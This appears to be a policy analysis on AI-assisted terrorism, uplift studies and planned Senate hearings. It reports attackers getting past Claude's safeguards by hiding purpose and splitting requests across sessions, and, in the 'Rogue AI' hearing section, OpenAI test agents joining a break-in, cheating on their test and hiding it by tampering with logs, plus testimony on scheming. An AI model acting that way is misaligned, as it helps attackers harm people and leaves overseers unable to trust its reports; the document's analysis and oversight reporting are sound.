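Her sentence combines the claims that someone will try to use AI in a major attack, that AI will make a real difference to the attempt, and that Congress could prevent it. Strictly speaking, she said only that an attacker will use AI, which would be true even if the attacker just asked a chatbot when a building opens. But better safeguards could prevent an attack only if the AI's help matters, so the case for legislation depends on the second claim.

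### People who have already tried

Few people dispute that someone will attempt an AI-assisted attack. August Pfluger, the Republican who asked the GAO for a separate study of AI and terrorism, wrote that extremists "will inevitably" look for ways to exploit the technology, according to his office's *Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism*. ABC News's story on the GAO report cited cases in Florida, Canada and Yemen, and police and court records contain others.

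On 1 January 2025 a US soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the explosives he had packed into it went off. The blast injured seven people. Las Vegas police said the following week that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information that was already public and warned him against illegal acts.

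That May, a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to a federal criminal complaint against his alleged supplier, he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. In both bombings, the authorities said the attacker had asked a chatbot about explosives, but not that it had picked the target and written the whole plan, as the platforms did for the GAO.

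The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people and wounded five, is unusually well documented. The local prosecutor gave the news site Florida Phoenix more than 13,000 messages between ChatGPT and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, who was a student there. He asked the chatbot about homework, haircuts and women. In the hours before the shooting, he asked when the student union was busiest, how to operate his guns and how the country would react to an attack at the university. He sent his last question three minutes before the shooting began. ChatGPT answered his questions without treating the combination as a warning.

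Ikner has pleaded not guilty, as Payne (2025) reported in *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed*. A court has since moved the trial to 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. His prosecutors had told him they would charge a person with murder for giving the same advice, as NPR reported in *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), but Uthmeier admitted he was not sure the company was criminally liable.

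The messages show that Ikner consulted ChatGPT, but not that he needed it. Payne reported that, according to investigators, he used a gun that had been his stepmother's service weapon, so he didn't need a chatbot to get one. A student can also find out when the student union is busy by going there. The answers about operating the guns may have mattered more, because he asked minutes before the attack and had little time to look elsewhere, though he could have found the same information in a manual a day earlier.

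Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's automated system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company banned the account after a human review. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company did not tell the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. Victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators had seen a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

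It is much less clear what ChatGPT contributed to the attack. OpenAI has told the Canadian authorities that the attacker discussed scenarios involving gun violence, NPR reported. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were the conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to coach the attacker, but it did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). In November, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had given practical advice about weapons (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). These allegations may become easier to check, since OpenAI has lost a legal bid to keep the chats private (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

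ABC News described the case in Yemen as an unsuccessful attempt to build missiles with AI. The weapon apparently failed, but its builders got some of the help they wanted from AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programs. Its members used Claude Code in place of human programmers to develop guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all, partly because the members hid the software's purpose and split the work across many sessions.

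The cell test-fired a rocket, but the test seems to have failed, and within hours its members went back to Claude to ask why. Anthropic found no evidence that they ever had a working weapon in service. The company banned their accounts, but they had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. They were also far more skilled than the attacker in the GAO's warning. Anthropic wrote that the people in its weapons cases already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware.

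Planning a crime with a chatbot can also expose the plan. Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, admitted that he had used ChatGPT to plan the murder of a former girlfriend, according to court documents cited in Gestión's *Condenan en Florida a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026). OpenAI had reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty in a stalking case, according to Colton's *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026). Zhou had one intended victim, so this was not the kind of attack Hassan has in mind. But his case shows that chatbots have an advantage over books for the police, because a company can see what its users ask. The police still depend on the company's judgment about whom to report, and OpenAI reported Zhou but not the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

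A lawsuit against Google raises the possibility that a chatbot could give someone the idea of an attack. The family of a Florida man who died by suicide alleges that Gemini pushed him to stage a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport, NPR reported. Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence and that the chatbot had referred the man to a crisis hotline many times. No court has ruled on the claim. The GAO's tests could not show whether a chatbot can give someone the idea of an attack, because its investigators already had one in mind when they began.

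These cases show that some people planning violence turn to AI, but more such cases would not necessarily show that AI is making violence more common. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day, and some of them will be planning crimes. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used one even if its answers make no difference, just as nearly all attackers now have phones.

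Hassan also did not define a "major" attack. If a shooting that kills eight people counts as major, and if the Tumbler Ridge chats contain what the press has alleged, the event she warned of has already happened, though not in the United States. If she meant something on the scale of the GAO's bomb scenarios, none of these cases was nearly large enough.

### How much AI adds

The GAO said that AI saved its investigators time but gave them no new information. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* that the GAO counted a plan as "viable" if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". A plan someone put together in a library could also meet that definition, so a viable plan is not in itself evidence of uplift.

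Speed could still make an attack more likely. A person who would lose interest after a week of reading might persist through an afternoon of conversation with a chatbot. Shorter preparation also gives relatives and the police less time to notice. But research is only part of preparing an attack. If a plot takes three weeks of research and two months of buying and building, cutting the research to one day would shorten the whole plot by only about a quarter.

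Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a controlled trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. Some could use the model with its safeguards removed, and the rest had only the internet. The group with Opus 4 scored an average of 63 percent, about two and a half times the internet group's 25 percent, according to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model.

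In a larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet while they attempted a series of virology tasks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the series, against 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to a large help.

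Only about nine people finished the whole series, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, it showed much less improvement in hands-on work, if any, than the large improvement Anthropic found in written plans. The GAO tested written plans, where one would expect AI to look most useful.

Neither trial measured how much AI would help with a car bomb or an attack on a substation. Building a bomb probably takes less skill than laboratory biology, which takes a long time to learn, but more than the Florida State shooting, which required very little. The trials also used models from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

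In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic tested how well models could, by themselves, write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. Each trial allowed up to 12 launches, and the model could improve its code after each one. Claude Opus 5 hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80 percent of launches, but its average across nine settings was 20 percent. No model could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged or trying to escape.

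This is evidence that AI can do the task, but it doesn't show how much AI would help people do it, because no human engineers attempted the same task with and without AI. A simulation also leaves out the difficulty of making a real drone work. Anthropic wrote that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now.

Another of Anthropic's tests is relevant to the GAO's claim about speed. Models had to work out which accounts in a set of simulated social media posts belonged to the same person. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes for a typical set. Anthropic estimates that a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read one, though nobody timed an analyst on the task. The result makes the GAO's "hours, rather than weeks or months" more plausible for the research behind an attack, but the test did not cover building the weapon.

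The uplift AI gives attackers is probably growing. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said models were better at optimising drones and missile software than a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic has some interest in making its models sound powerful, but its drone tests are consistent with his claim, since the weaker models mostly failed and the stronger ones did much better.

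### The sceptics' arguments

OpenAI's defence in the Florida case was that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" that anyone could find in public sources online, NPR reported. A chatbot adds no risk if a search engine would have done just as well, and that seems true of much of what Ikner asked. The defence is less convincing for a long and complicated plan, because a search engine leaves the user to check the facts, fit them together and adapt them to a particular place. All the participants in Anthropic's biology trial had the internet, but those who also had Claude wrote much better plans.

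A search engine also has fewer opportunities to refuse. OpenAI and its competitors can build chatbots that detect a worrying series of questions, so it is reasonable to expect more of these companies even when the individual facts are public. However, the companies' greater responsibility to the public is not evidence that the facts are more dangerous when a chatbot supplies them.

Other sceptics say a lack of information was never the main obstacle. Very few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do often fail because they lose their nerve, attract attention or build something that doesn't work. The laboratory trial and the failed rocket test in Yemen both support this view.

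But even a small uplift could lead to more deaths if enough people try. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously attempted an attack and 1 percent succeeded. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, there would be 14 successful attacks instead of 10. These invented figures show why an effect too small for a trial to detect could still matter to a homeland security committee. AI can also help attackers after a failure. The cell in Yemen went back to Claude to find out what had gone wrong with its rocket, and it could not have looked up its particular case in a textbook.

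The two objections are strongest for different kinds of attack. An attacker planning a simple shooting needs little information and can find it anywhere, so AI adds little. For a biological weapon, AI may add a lot of information, but the attacker still needs rare practical skills. AI could make the most difference to attacks that are hard to plan and fairly easy to carry out. The GAO's scenarios may fit that description, but, as Lichtenberg noted, the GAO did not test every step of the plans.

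Sceptics also point out that company safeguards don't control open-weight models once people have downloaded them, so attackers refused by Claude or ChatGPT could switch to one. This is a good argument against relying on company safeguards, but it is not a reason to think that AI is harmless, because the danger is greater if an attacker can get the same help from a model that nobody controls.

For now, open-weight models are not quite as good as the leading closed models. In Anthropic's drone test, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit its target on 1.6 percent of launches across all settings, against 20 percent for Opus 5. The gap was much smaller in other tests. When models estimated where users lived from their online posts, Kimi K3's typical error was 26 kilometres, against about 20 for the best Claude models. Safeguards on the leading platforms therefore keep attackers from getting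 the best help with some tasks, but only until open-weight models catch up.

Some users already combine Claude with other models. Anthropic found that a military researcher in China was running a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. In another case, a service for biologists in countries where Claude is unavailable sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service, but the operator was back within days.

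Those users, however, were skilled and organised. People acting alone seem to turn to whatever they already use. The Las Vegas bomber, Ikner, Van Rootselaar and Zhou all used ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, and Ikner had also been asking it what to wear. Better safeguards on popular platforms could stop or expose some people like them, even though a determined group would find a way around those safeguards.

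### Whether Congress could prevent it

Hassan said what would happen if Congress does nothing, which doesn't mean that a law would prevent an attack. A law could help only if AI adds something to an attack, companies can withhold or detect that help, and attackers can't get it just as easily elsewhere.

AI companies cannot at present completely withhold help from attackers. According to Lichtenberg, the GAO report cites a June statement in which Anthropic said that every safeguard in use in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Congress cannot change that by ordering companies to make safeguards that never fail, but it could require them to make jailbreaks slower and harder, which would defeat some attackers. In Anthropic's account of an Iranian hacker, Claude refused nine out of ten of the hacker's openly malicious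 requests but did less well when the hacker broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

Even if Congress does nothing, others are already acting. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for going to the police, and O'Leary wrote afterwards that under the new rules the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. Anthropic has added software to detect and block work on weapons and powerful explosives. Uthmeier and the victims' lawyers are trying to hold OpenAI responsible under existing law. A new law should be compared with these efforts, which may be inadequate, rather than with no action at all. Companies can drop voluntary measures when they become expensive, and a law would make that harder.

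"When, not if" doesn't specify a time frame. Any event with a constant chance of happening each year will almost certainly happen eventually. If the chance of a major AI-assisted attack were 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one would be 40 percent over ten years and 92 percent over fifty. A law that halved the yearly chance would reduce those figures to 22 and 72 percent. An attack would still be almost certain eventually, but the first would probably come later, and there would probably be fewer attacks over time. Nobody knows the real yearly chance, or whether any law could halve it.

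## What is planned for January, and what can the committee do?

Hassan told reporters on an 18 November conference call that one of her first hearings in the new Congress will focus on AI risks and ways to improve safety, Mascaro reported. As of 5 December 2026, she does not appear to have announced a date, a title or any witnesses. It is unclear whether she has invited any of the four companies.

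The new Congress begins in January, so "one of the first" hearings could take place in February or later. Mascaro's article and the version CBS News published as *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* use the plural "hearings", so Hassan may be planning a series, but she has publicly promised only one on this subject.

The hearing will have to compete for time with other investigations. Hendrix and Jackson sort the technology investigations that members of Congress have promised into ten groups. One group covers surveillance and the Department of Homeland Security, which Hassan's committee oversees.

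A hearing planned for 10 December in the House, which Republicans still control, is separate from Hassan's planned hearings but easy to mistake for one of them because its title echoes her warning. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces a session of its cybersecurity subcommittee on advanced AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The four witnesses listed so far include Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, and a fellow of the AI Now Institute, a research group, and none of the four works for a company whose platform the GAO tested.

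### The steps before a first hearing

The Senate first has to adopt the resolution that makes Hassan chair, which could happen in the first days of January or, as in 2021, a month later. The committee has eight Republicans and seven Democrats in the outgoing Congress. Democrats will get the majority of its seats in the new one, and they have to replace Peters.

The committee then adopts its rules of procedure, which the Senate requires every committee to publish by 1 March in the first year of a Congress. Under Peters, the committee adopted its rules on 9 February 2023, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Rules of Procedure* (2023).

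A committee can apparently hold hearings before it agrees on new rules. The Senate Commerce Committee held hearings in spring 2025, including one on AI in May at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. It still had not agreed on rules for the current Congress when the law firm Covington published *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) that June. Covington thought the likely reason was a dispute over whether the committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, should be able to issue subpoenas alone.

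Under its *Rules of Procedure* (2025), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee must then publicly announce the date, time and subject of the hearing at least a week ahead, unless it finds good cause to hold it sooner. Witnesses must submit written statements two working days before they appear. If the Senate organised in the first week of January and Hassan gave notice at once, she could hold the hearing by mid-January. Late January or February seems more likely, since her staff also have to find witnesses and prepare questions.

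If the hearing were delayed until March, the committee would first need new funding. The Senate resolution that pays for its work and sets out its investigative powers expires on 28 February 2027. It allows the committee just under $6 million for the five months before that date. The Senate usually renews this funding without much trouble, but it approved the current resolution only two days before the money was needed.

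### Witnesses, subpoenas and documents

Most people who testify before Congress do so at a committee's invitation, which they can decline. Hassan will choose most of the witnesses, but Republicans, as the minority, can call their own witnesses on at least one day of the hearings if a majority of them ask. The chair may put witnesses under oath. Only one senator has to be present to take testimony, so Republicans could not stop a hearing by staying away.

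If a company declines an invitation, Hassan may be able to issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over records. The rules the committee adopts will determine whether she needs anyone else's agreement. The 2025 rules, written under Republican control, let the chair decide alone. Under those rules, she would have to notify the ranking member and wait 72 hours, not counting weekends, but could skip the wait by certifying in writing that the subpoena was urgent.

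The 2023 rules, written under Democratic control, gave the minority more protection. To issue a subpoena, the chair needed the ranking member's approval, or three working days without a written objection. If the ranking member objected, the committee could still authorise the subpoena by a vote. At least one member of the minority had to be present for that vote, so a united minority could have delayed it by not turning up.

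Hassan therefore has an incentive to keep the Republicans' version. Most Senate committees let the chair authorise subpoenas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*, so keeping it would not be unusual. If the committee keeps using its old rules until it adopts new ones, as the Commerce Committee seems to have done in 2025, she could authorise subpoenas from her first day as chair.

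A subpoena can cover "memoranda, documents, records, or any other materials". The committee can also order depositions, in which senators or staff question a witness, normally in private, before or after a hearing. Depositions would suit the engineers and investigators who handle dangerous requests at AI companies. They know the details better than a chief executive does, and staff can question them for hours, while a senator at a hearing usually gets a few minutes.

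A company that defies a subpoena faces no immediate penalty. The Senate would have to vote either to refer the matter to federal prosecutors, who answer to the Trump administration, or to ask a court to order compliance. Either could take months. Committees and companies therefore usually negotiate over what the company will provide. The threat of a subpoena mainly strengthens the committee's position in those talks.

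Some of what senators need to know is too dangerous to discuss in public, including the prompts that the GAO withheld. Hearings are open by default, but a majority of the committee can vote to close one for any of six reasons. Two of them could apply here:

- The testimony would reveal something that must stay secret in the interests of national defense.
- It would reveal trade secrets or commercial information that the law requires officials to keep confidential, or that the government obtained in confidence and must protect to avoid harming a company's competitive position.

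Neither reason clearly covers a method for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The method isn't a trade secret of the company whose product it defeats, and it may not count as a defence secret if the GAO used well-known techniques. The committee would probably cite defence secrets anyway, since the plans described attacks on American cities and the electrical grid. It could also avoid the problem by having the GAO brief senators privately instead of testifying. A senator who leaks the committee's confidential business risks expulsion from the Senate.

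The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, on which Hassan sits, can run a longer inquiry. It can write its own subpoena rules, although it must normally give the full committee's chair and ranking member two working days' notice. Its legal powers are otherwise much the same as the full committee's. Its main advantage is a staff that can spend months on one subject and then publish a report. A hearing in January could introduce the subject, and the subcommittee could go through the companies' records afterwards.

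### What the committee can investigate and what it can legislate on

The committee can investigate a much wider range of subjects than it can write laws about. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 119th Congress* lists the subjects on which the committee receives bills, including most of the Department of Homeland Security, the organisation of the executive branch, the civil service, government information and the Postal Service. The list does not include AI developers or any other private industry.

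The committee's power to investigate comes mainly from the funding resolution. The resolution lets it investigate crime that affects national health, welfare and safety, including computer fraud, and the effectiveness of the government's national security methods. Its inquiries may extend to the records and activities of "any persons, corporation, or other entity". An AI company would therefore have a weak argument that the committee lacks the authority to ask how the company's chatbot helped someone plan a bombing.

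A bill that told the company how to test that chatbot would probably go to the Commerce Committee, because the Senate generally sends a bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, and Commerce handles interstate commerce and science and technology policy. The committee's leaders from both parties have already taken positions on AI. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reports that Cruz proposed a "light" regulatory approach and a bill to let companies seek decade-long waivers from federal regulations. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, wants federal agencies and the National Laboratories to lead the testing of the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

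A bill's wording affects which committee it is sent to. Hassan's committee would have a good claim to a bill that required AI companies to report suspected attack planning to the Department of Homeland Security and told the department how to respond. The Commerce Committee would have a stronger claim than Hassan's to a bill that required companies to pass a safety test before releasing a model. Some Democrats would rather create a new committee for AI.

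Hassan's committee can act on the GAO report without a bill. Its duties include examining GAO reports and sending the Senate any recommendations it thinks "necessary or desirable" on their subject matter. The GAO made no recommendations in this report, so the committee could write the first ones.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

The nearest precedent is the disaster management subcommittee's hearing of 30 September 2026, *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*. Josh Hawley, Hassan's partner in the letters about scams, chaired it, and Andy Kim of New Jersey was the senior Democrat. Much of the hearing concerned a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

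Five witnesses testified under oath, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). None of them worked for a leading AI developer or a federal agency. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said that it received the invitation on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Hassan could invite executives several weeks ahead, which would make it harder for them to cite short notice and leave time to subpoena anyone who declined.

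Chris Painter, the president of METR, which had investigated the break-in, gave the most detailed account of it. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he urged that policymakers get reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, in part by interfering with logs.

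Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, spoke about scheming. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes scheming as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals. He recommended that independent evaluators test models throughout development and that companies keep models' written reasoning open to inspection. A senator asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model the year before.

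The fifth witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he estimated about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. If they did, he said, people would depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening inside those companies.

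Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought state negligence and product liability law, along with federal rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, might already apply when an AI agent causes harm. Criminal law is harder to use because it often requires proof of intent, a standard written for people. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company has to pay even if nobody proves it was careless.

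That reasoning does not fully apply to the GAO's scenarios. When someone uses a chatbot to plan a bombing, the attacker's intent is usually clear, and prosecutors can charge that person. The difficult legal question is how much responsibility the company shares for a crime someone else chose to commit.

Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, gave the testimony most relevant to the GAO report. He said AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". Seven weeks later, the GAO made much the same argument about attack plans. Gaudette's example, as Liu reported, was a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An attacker's AI system picked out the network that controls the utility's equipment, then tried thousands of passwords in quick succession. It failed to get in because the utility had replaced its default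 passwords.

This case shows that safeguards on AI platforms are only one line of defence, because a simple precaution by the target stopped an attacker who already had help from AI. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly. The committee could address that within its jurisdiction, because the federal agency that helps utilities with cybersecurity is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

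Senators disagreed within both parties. Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for damage their products cause, which Roll Call described as at odds with the White House and much of his party. Two other Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to keep up with China. Peters, a Democrat, also worried that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too. But Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate without controls. Democrats generally favoured mandatory safety standards, and Kim said voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough.

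The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The hearing did little to prompt the bill, because Hawley had announced his plans the day before, but it gave him publicity and expert support. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before 3 January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to start again.

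The committee could learn more at Hassan's hearing if AI companies and federal agencies testify. The September witnesses could describe what had gone wrong and propose remedies, but none could speak for an AI company about how it handles dangerous users.

### What testimony and documents could reveal

Hassan could ask the companies how their current models would do on the GAO's tests. She could also ask the GAO to repeat the tests before the hearing or soon after it, and ask the companies for the results of their own tests on attack planning, including the ones their models failed.

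In a private briefing, senators could also ask the GAO which letter stood for which company, how many prompts each platform had refused and how much effort it took to get around the refusals. The answers could show whether one company's safeguards were much more resistant than the others'. Such a difference would be worth investigating further, though the answers would not support a ranking.

Senators could also ask how often the companies detect users who are planning attacks. This rate can't be calculated from the number of suspended accounts, because that number leaves out everyone the company missed. A company that suspended 1,000 such users in a month might have caught nearly everyone planning an attack or only a few percent of them. Covert tests could measure the rate, since the testers know how many attempts they made. If they made 100 varied attempts and the company flagged 60, its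 detection rate for attempts like those would be about 60 percent, give or take ten points.

On a smaller scale, the committee could check how the companies responded to the GAO's own tests. One platform locked the investigators' account, but it is not clear whether employees at any of the companies noticed the tests or read the conversations. Company records might show whether they did, but those records may no longer exist, because the tests took place in spring 2026 and AI companies delete some user data after a set period. Hassan could ask the four companies now to preserve the relevant records, although she cannot yet back the request with a subpoena. The GAO would probably have to tell the companies which accounts it had used.

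When a company detects someone dangerous, it has to decide whether to call the police, as OpenAI had to with Darren Zhou and the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The committee could ask all four companies for their written criteria for reporting someone to the police, how many people they reported each year, and how long they typically took to report someone after a warning. It could also ask whether any of them reported the GAO's investigators, who spent hours asking for help with a bombing or an attack on the grid.

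A company can also report too readily and send the police too many false alarms. If a chatbot had 500 million daily users and the company reported one in a million each day, the police would receive 500 reports a day. Most would probably concern novelists, angry teenagers and people with morbid curiosity. Senators would therefore also need to know how many past reports had led the police to a real threat.

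The companies may resist giving such details under oath. OpenAI faces a criminal investigation in Florida and lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, and on 29 September an advocacy group sued it over the Hugging Face break-in, as Liu reported. Anything its executives say to the Senate could become evidence in those cases, so its lawyers will want short, careful answers. Employees may have written more candidly in internal documents that predate the lawsuits. A subpoena for those documents would be harder to ignore than the letters Hassan and Hawley sent about scams.

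Senators could also ask the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security what they do with reports from AI companies, including who reads them, how quickly the agencies act on them and whether they share them with local police. At the September hearing, Gaudette asked for a clearer federal point of contact for utilities under attack. AI companies may need one too, particularly when they aren't sure where a user is.

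Officials could give some of their answers in a closed session, but they may not cooperate fully with a Democratic chair. The law that lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court largely excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity. The GAO may get more information, because it has a legal right to see agencies' records and Pfluger has already asked it to study how those agencies work with technology companies against terrorism.

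## Which committee will lead on AI in the new Senate?

As of 5 December 2026, Senate Democrats have not decided who will lead their work on AI. Several want a new AI committee, while others would leave the work to existing committees, including the one Hassan expects to chair. She can hold her hearing either way, but the decision will affect who writes any legislation that follows. She does not appear to have taken a public position on which committee should lead.

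### Proposals for a new committee

In early September, Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a member of the Homeland Security Committee, asked Senate leaders of both parties to create a select committee on AI. The Senate creates a select committee for a particular subject and decides what powers to give it. Gallego was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could destroy humanity. Gallego wanted the parties to share leadership of the committee, which would have subpoena power and recommend legislation, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

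Gallego's committee would hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure and energy use. The GAO's tests would be a small part of its work.

On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for a bipartisan select committee, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep up with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

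In November the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. The day after Hassan promised her hearing, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, and asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). His fears included blackouts and acts of terror, which resemble the GAO's two scenarios, but he did not mention its report.

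Hickenlooper suggested that the Senate "consider" a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep pace with AI. It would complement the existing committees, but he did not say whether it could send bills to the floor. He also said creating it would help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI. That partisan reason could make it harder to attract the Republicans whom Gallego and Luján want to include.

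Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of senators and representatives. He argued that AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, so a joint committee could hear from a range of experts and develop legislation that covers several committees' subjects. He also wanted the existing committees to oversee AI companies more closely (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

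Van Hollen would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The GAO now does some of that work. A revived office could give every committee technical help, which would address part of the argument for a new committee without taking jurisdiction from existing ones.

### The contest between Schumer and Van Hollen

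More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to exit polls cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Van Hollen made regulating AI a central part of his campaign. At a news conference on 19 November, he said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that he proposed changing the Senate's procedures so that powerful companies could not stall bills indefinitely.

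Schumer won the leadership vote, held by secret ballot on 1 December, by 38 to 12. The count comes from two people familiar with the results, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The 50 votes are six fewer than the seats Democrats and their allies will hold, and it is unclear whether the missing senators were absent or abstained.

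The result doesn't show that Democrats rejected a new AI committee. Van Hollen ran as the candidate of the party's progressive wing, and several of the incoming senators who backed him argued that voters wanted a change of leadership. A senator could easily have voted for Schumer and still want a select committee. Lee (2026), in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, put Van Hollen's support at 12. That is a minimum for the number of Democrats who wanted a different leader, but it is little evidence of their views on committees.

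Schumer does not appear to have endorsed or ruled out a new committee. Before the vote, his spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had spent months working with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda, so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers. This suggests Schumer will rely on the existing committees, at least at first, which would suit Hassan's plans.

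Schumer tried a similar approach when he was last majority leader. In 2023 he led a bipartisan group of four senators who organised briefings and forums on AI. He expected each committee to contribute ideas about its own subjects. That July he predicted a package of legislation within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*.

The group held eight forums and invited the whole Senate to them. At the first, Schumer asked the guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. Schumer said afterwards that everyone raised a hand. The group published its recommendations in May 2024 and passed them to the committees to work out what was possible (Fortune, 2024). Schumer then met the committee chairs and urged them to send bills to the floor (Senate Democrats, *Majority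 Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*). Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the time Democrats lost their majority in January 2025.

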